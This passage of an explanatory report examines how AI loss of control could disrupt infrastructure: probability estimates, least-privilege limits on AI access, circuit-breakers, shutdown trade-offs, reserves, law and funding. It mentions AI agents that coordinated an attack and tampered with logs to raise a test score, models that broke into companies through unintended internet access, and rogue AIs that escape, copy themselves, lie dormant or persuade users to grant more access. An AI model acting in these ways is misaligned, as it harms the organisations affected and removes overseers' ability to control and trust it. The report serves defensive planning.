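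Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the storytellers independent of the underwriters. One good reason is that detail makes a story more believable even though it makes it less likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the first question also covered floods caused by Californian earthquakes. A vivid account of an AI shutting down ports could mislead readers in the same way. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect their method to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

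The method still depends on judgement. An underwriter who has never seen a claim for this kind of catastrophe has no data to check a guess against, and several underwriters could make the same mistake.

Estimates of the damage are also hard to compare, because researchers count different things. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* tries to solve this with one model for every scenario, the dynamic inoperability input-output model, which economists first developed for natural disasters. Its central equation is:

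q = Aq + c

Here q is the share of normal output that each industry loses, c is the share lost directly to the attack, and A describes how much each industry depends on the others. Suppose an attack directly cuts electricity output by 20 per cent. If freight loses half a per cent for every per cent of lost electricity, and electricity loses a tenth of a per cent for every per cent of lost freight, electricity ends up 21.1 per cent below normal and freight 10.5 per cent. The "dynamic" version also models each industry's recovery over time.

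This makes costs easier to compare, but it measures lost output, not deaths. It also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the disruption, whereas a hospital with a generator may run normally for two days and then lose almost all its capacity when the fuel runs out.

### How linked steps change the odds

Multiplying probabilities can also produce a badly wrong estimate. The table uses the five steps that Sienicki and Sienicki set out. Its numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk.

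| Step | Each step independent | Success makes later steps likelier |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system goes wrong | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| This has serious effects in the world | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The effects spread | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| People fail to stop them | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Recovery fails | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| All five happen | 0.2% | 5% |

Each number in the right-hand column is the chance of a step once the earlier ones have happened. Both columns start with the same chance that an AI goes wrong, but the final result is about 20 times higher in the right-hand column.

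Steps can be linked like this even if no step directly causes the next. Suppose one misaligned AI in ten has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step because it is very capable, and the other nine have about a 23 per cent chance. The average chance at each step is still 30 per cent, but about 6 per cent of the AIs would complete all five steps, nearly all of them from the capable group. Multiplying the five averages would give 0.2 per cent, which is far too low.

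Overestimating the likelihood is just as easy. If each of the five numbers were 1.5 times too high, their product would be about 7.6 times too high. Success at an early step could also make later steps less likely, because a serious infrastructure failure might lead governments to disconnect AI systems before the next one.

The answer also depends on how much harm counts as mass harm. A failure of emergency calls in one country could kill dozens of people without spreading to any other service. If that counts, the third step in the right-hand column can be left out, which raises the result from 5 to about 8 per cent. A famine would need an extra step, because the disruption would also have to last for months. If that step had a 10 per cent chance, the result would fall to 0.5 per cent.

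## What would limit the damage?

Halving the chance of any one step in the five-step argument for catastrophe halves the chance that all five occur, provided the other steps stay as likely as before. This holds whether a defence stops an AI from misbehaving or helps a city recover afterwards. Governments and companies can therefore start with the cheapest and most reliable defences, without waiting for researchers to solve alignment.

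*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They judged that efforts to prevent harm were not enough by themselves, and made society's resilience a separate research priority. They also thought existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

### Limits on what an AI can reach

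The loss-of-control playbook by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) focuses on three things an operator can control, rather than on an AI's abilities and inclinations, which researchers still understand poorly. The deployment context is the AI's job and the setting in which it works. Affordances are the resources and openings that let the AI affect the world, such as an internet connection or a link to a pump. Permissions are what people authorise the AI to do with those affordances.

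Suppose a water company wants an AI to predict when its pumps will wear out. Under this scheme, the company would first recognise that a waterworks is a high-stakes setting and work out which other services might fail if the AI went wrong. Next, it would leave out any connection the AI doesn't need. Predicting wear requires readings from the pumps but not the ability to stop them, so the company would not install a link that let the AI stop them. Finally, it would grant the AI only the permissions the task requires, a long-standing rule in computer security called least privilege. For example, the AI might be able to read maintenance records but not change them.

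An AI's affordances, such as internet access, need to be checked separately from its permissions. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to wrong permissions. The Claude models that broke into real companies had an internet connection that nobody meant to give them. Disconnecting a model is much more reliable than telling it that it is offline.

Stix and colleagues warn that a more advanced AI might persuade a poorly informed user to give it more access. Companies could also expand an AI's access to save money. For example, a company that saves time by letting an AI approve small repairs has a reason to let it approve larger ones. The team expects this pressure to lead eventually to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers one. Society would then have to maintain testing, monitoring and emergency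 plans indefinitely.

These limits offer less protection against an AI that breaks in from outside, although a utility with fewer connections also has fewer ways for an intruder to get in.

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries advise operators to ask first whether they need AI, since an established tool may do the job. Operators who do use it should send data out of the industrial network for the AI to analyse, rather than give the AI lasting access to that network. They should limit its active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision. They should also be able to return any process that uses AI to older automation or manual control.

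The guidance gives a fictional example of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed for this AI is that the operator might replace equipment too early. An AI that only gives advice can do only limited harm if staff keep making their own checks. But the agencies warn that people who rely on AI can miss whatever it misses, and can lose the skill to run equipment without it. They recommend training staff to check its output with separate sensors or their own senses.

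Human approval is less useful when events move fast. The Spanish grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, which is too little time for a person to review a series of decisions.

### Stopping a failure from spreading

Separating connected systems can stop a failure from spreading. In 2003, automatic equipment disconnected Italy from the European grid, and the rest of the grid kept working. But operators also use the links between systems to stop failures. In most versions of Korkali's simulations, adding communications links made a power grid more robust. A utility would therefore do better to separate its industrial network from its office computers and the internet than to give up remote communications.

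Manual fallback kept water flowing in Braham and let workers at Nagoya keep loading ships. Both places had people who knew what to do, and neither had to work this way for more than three days. An operator can only find out whether its staff could last longer by having them practise, which makes the service less efficient for a while.

Some failures happen too fast for either defence to work unless it is automatic. Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. The loss is accidental when nobody can manage the AI systems because they interact too quickly or because people depend on them too heavily. It is adversarial when an AI deliberately works against human control.

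For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which people set up in advance and which act without waiting for a decision. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. Circuit-breakers rely on the trouble ending once the systems stop interacting, so that engineers can investigate and reset them quickly. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the AI disconnected.

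A quick reset would be a mistake against an adversary, which could then resume its attack. Gruetzemacher instead recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Each step would need approval from more senior officials and would stay in place until officials had confirmed that the threat was gone.

He divides both kinds of response into three classes, according to how severe the incident is and how much harm the response would do.

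| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: local measures, affecting one data centre at most | Automatic off-switches, isolation of the AI, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools to counter the rogue AI |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, division of national networks, limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
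| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cuts to the links between them | Shutdown of power and industrial production |

Gruetzemacher thinks automatic cut-outs are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would do so much harm. He makes a possible exception where people can no longer respond.

The scheme works only if someone can tell which kind of incident is happening, and the paper doesn't cover how to detect or verify one. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents would have been hard to classify. The agents acted only to get a better test score, which suggests an accident, but they coordinated an attack and tampered with logs, as an adversary might. It would be safer to treat such a case as adversarial until investigators understood it.

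A circuit-breaker that disconnects the AI would also do little about what Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, in which people rely on AI for years and forget how to work without it, because disconnecting the AI would then stop the service. Circuit-breakers therefore work only if people can still run the service manually, or at least if older automation still works.

### The shutdown dilemma

An AI needs computers, networks and electricity, so people can stop it by shutting these down, but people need them too. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so a government that used them could cause the disaster it feared from the AI.

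Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous. Soon after an AI escapes, it may still depend on a few computers that the authorities can identify. Later it may have copies in many countries, and stopping it could require a much wider shutdown. Officials could therefore cause less disruption by acting early, but they would have less evidence that a shutdown was needed.

A simple calculation shows what they would have to weigh. Let p be the chance that the AI will cause a catastrophe if nobody stops it, s the chance that a shutdown would prevent this, H the number of deaths in the catastrophe and C the number of deaths from the shutdown. Counting only lives, a shutdown is worthwhile if:

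p × s × H > C

Suppose the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and the shutdown would kill 1 million and have a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. Officials should then order the shutdown if they think the chance of catastrophe is above 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and in a real emergency nobody would know any of them with confidence.

Gruetzemacher suggests responding once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the response itself would do. This keeps the response proportionate, but it could mean waiting too long, because a shutdown can prevent only future harm.

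Officials would also struggle to know when to turn everything back on. Copies of an adversarial AI might lie dormant and start again when the power returned, so officials would have to remove the threat first, and more people would die with each week of delay. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal by RAND's Michael Vermeer to build an AI that hunts down the rogue one. This second AI would probably need as much freedom as its target, which would create a new danger. Replacing the computers and network equipment would be the most reliable solution, but it would be so expensive that Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would do it except after a near-existential disaster.

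### Would preparation make it easier to act?

Gruetzemacher argues that a society with enough food, medicine and backup power could withstand a shutdown, so its leaders would be more willing to order one. If preparation reduced the deaths from a shutdown in the example from 1 million to 100,000, it would make sense to order a shutdown when the chance of catastrophe was only 0.2 per cent.

But a lower threshold means more false alarms. A shutdown ordered at exactly 0.2 per cent would be unnecessary 499 times out of 500. If officials ordered more than ten times as many shutdowns as before, the shutdowns would kill more people in total, despite the preparations. That could still be worthwhile if the probability estimates were accurate, but officials would have no past incidents to base them on.

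It is also unclear whether leaders' reluctance to disconnect infrastructure is the main obstacle. The players in RAND's exercise were willing to do it but unsure how, so clear plans might have helped them more than stockpiled supplies. But players don't have to live with the results, so real leaders might hesitate much longer.

In an article for PoliticsHome, the chair of a House of Lords inquiry describes evidence from the ambassadors of Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark that their governments routinely prepare every citizen for emergencies. The chair says this reassures people rather than alarming them. But official advice in these countries is to keep three days' to a week's supplies at home, which would cover a brief network shutdown but not months without power. These governments have also never had to decide whether to cut off their own countries to stop an AI.

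Gruetzemacher also hopes that preparation would deter an AI from trying to take control, by making a takeover harder to plan and giving the AI more reason to believe that people would shut it down. This could work only on an AI that plans ahead, and even that AI might take the risk if it expected its developers to replace it soon.

Physical safeguards could make drastic shutdowns less necessary. Gruetzemacher proposes safeguards that software can't override, however intelligent it is. Large power stations would have an off-switch under human control, and restarting them would take two people. Robots would stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from a system that humans controlled. This authorisation system would create a new risk, because a fault in it could stop every robot at once, including those that deliver food.

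### Reserves, spare parts and restarting

Preparation is easier to justify because it would save lives after a long disruption from any cause. But *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) rejects the most obvious measure, storing enough food to last for years. Stockpiling would be very expensive and take years, and buying so much food would worsen malnutrition now.

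Smaller reserves are more practical. Finland stores at least six months' supply of grain for bread and requires drug companies to hold several months' supply of many important medicines. Medicines expire, so companies have to sell the oldest stock first and replace it. Some medicines, such as insulin, also need refrigeration, so a reserve of them would be of limited use without backup power.

Spare parts matter most for equipment that manufacturers build to order, such as large transformers. Repairs and improvements after damage to one Californian substation in 2013 took about a month and cost roughly $100 million, according to Denkenberger and colleagues. Utilities can save money by sharing spares, but a shared stock sized for one failure would run out if many utilities needed parts at once.

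Restarting a grid takes power stations that can start without outside electricity, and staff who have practised using them. By the end of 2026, Britain's electricity system operator must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total blackout, and all demand within five days, under a standard the government set in 2021. The operator may miss these targets if an attacker has damaged equipment, but it can plan and test against them. Gruetzemacher recommends bringing computers back in a restricted "safe mode" after an AI incident and keeping them in it until engineers have checked them.

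People would also need instructions, for example on how to make water safe or convert a car so that animals could pull it. Denkenberger and colleagues propose sending these over a radio network that would work without the internet or the grid. Ten large stations would broadcast across oceans to 4,000 small receivers, each connected to a computer and printer. They estimate that the network would cost $5 million and that 80 per cent of the world's population would live within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without motor vehicles. They want to test the instructions on untrained people first.

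Even clear instructions don't help if people think they are fake. In a poll of 1,000 British adults for the email company Exclaimer, 46 per cent had questioned whether a message they received was genuine, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Real warnings after a cyberattack often resemble scams, because both may ask people to change their passwords. Exclaimer sells email services, but its advice to give people another way to check a warning is sensible.

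### Preparation compared with AI safety research

Denkenberger and colleagues also ask whether money spent on the radio network, tested instructions and government plans would do more good than money spent on AI safety research. They measure this by the effect on humanity's long-term future, so a disaster counts mainly because civilisation might never fully recover. The preparations would cost roughly $30 million to $50 million in total.

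The researchers didn't have firm values for most inputs, so they gave each a range. A computer then drew values from these ranges thousands of times, and the team counted how often preparation did more good. They built two versions of the model. Denkenberger supplied most of the numbers for the first, which also used a poll taken at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, supplied the numbers for the second.

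| Average input or result | Denkenberger and the poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing industry worldwide | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if that happened | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that the spending would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Chance that the next dollar does more good than AI safety research | Over 99% | About 99% |
| Chance that the last dollar does more good | About 88% | About 50% |

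The estimated value of an extra dollar spent on preparation depends heavily on how little anyone has spent so far. The study assumes that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/S, where S is the total already spent. People had spent less than $100,000 on preparation, so the next dollar would do about 300 times as much good as one spent after the total had reached $30 million. The study assumes that spending on AI safety has already reached $3 billion, which makes an extra dollar there look much less valuable.

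The percentages also look more precise than they are, because they depend on guesses. Poll respondents had just watched a presentation on the subject. They chose from broad ranges, and the researchers recorded every answer between 10 and 100 per cent as 30 per cent. The average benefit per dollar is about 300 times higher in the first version of the model than in the second. Denkenberger's own organisation, ALLFED, does this kind of work, although two of the four authors had also published on AI safety. The paper acknowledges that uncertainty about the model should probably reduce confidence in the results.

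Some of the study's figures are outdated: its estimates of the value of AI safety research predate today's AI agents, and its estimate of the risk includes solar storms, which ALLFED's later work suggests are much less dangerous. But the study may undervalue preparation, because it treats AI and the loss of industry as separate risks. It mentions that people might cut off the world's power to stop a rogue AI, and preparation would help with both risks in that case. The study supports spending the first few million dollars on cheap plans and tests, but not moving large sums out of AI safety research.

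### What does the law require?

The EU has the most specific rules, but they don't apply yet. The AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk AI systems to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with a high-risk use, including in critical infrastructure, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws, they start in August 2028. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the delay gives the EU time to put technical standards and guidance in place.

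The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that not every AI system in these sectors counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's infrastructure category covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It would probably not cover an AI that schedules food deliveries or moves containers.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing security rules to more companies, including data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers. These companies would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours, even if the incident had not yet interrupted a service. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, and Business Quarter reported that the House of Lords would consider it again on 7 December. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), the main duties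 will probably not take effect until around 2028.

The bill is mainly about cybersecurity and doesn't set general limits on what AI may control. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) reports that in October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how security incidents involving AI happen, with details to follow in later regulations. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Lords committee called the country "underprepared" for potentially catastrophic risks and said the bill's scope was limited. The bill doesn't cover most of the public sector.

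In the United States, CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary. Operators of the high-voltage grid must meet mandatory security standards, but small water utilities don't have to assess their risks. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report serious incidents, but it doesn't restrict what a port or waterworks lets an AI control. No federal law appears to restrict this either. Stix and colleagues report that a bill introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control over AI is. That evaluation would not itself regulate infrastructure.

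### Who would pay?

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid many of these defences. A port that trains its staff to work on paper pays for hours that its competitors can use to move cargo. If the computers fail, much of the benefit of that training goes to people who never paid the port anything, such as patients waiting for medicine. Regulation can reduce this problem by making every competitor pay the same cost, although customers will probably bear some of it through higher prices.

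Limiting AI also has a downside, because AI can make infrastructure more reliable. In CISA's fictional example, the operator hopes that predicting generator failures will reduce downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The AI can predict failures without controlling the generator, so an operator could keep most of the benefit without giving it control. Operators would lose more by withholding control in jobs where the AI has to act within seconds.

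Strengthening equipment costs far more than writing plans. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly $20 billion, or about $60 per American, to protect the US grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions. Protection against cyberattacks would cost extra. The researchers assume in their models that having a backup plan would not, on average, change how much people do to protect the grid, but they had no data on this.

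Finland has paid for its emergency stocks through a small charge on energy, which spreads the cost across nearly everyone. A town with two water workers can't spread costs that widely, so it would need money from its state or national government. Poor countries that import their food would gain the most from grain reserves but have the least money to build them. They would do better to buy when grain is plentiful, as it is in 2026, because buying during a shortage would raise prices for everyone else.
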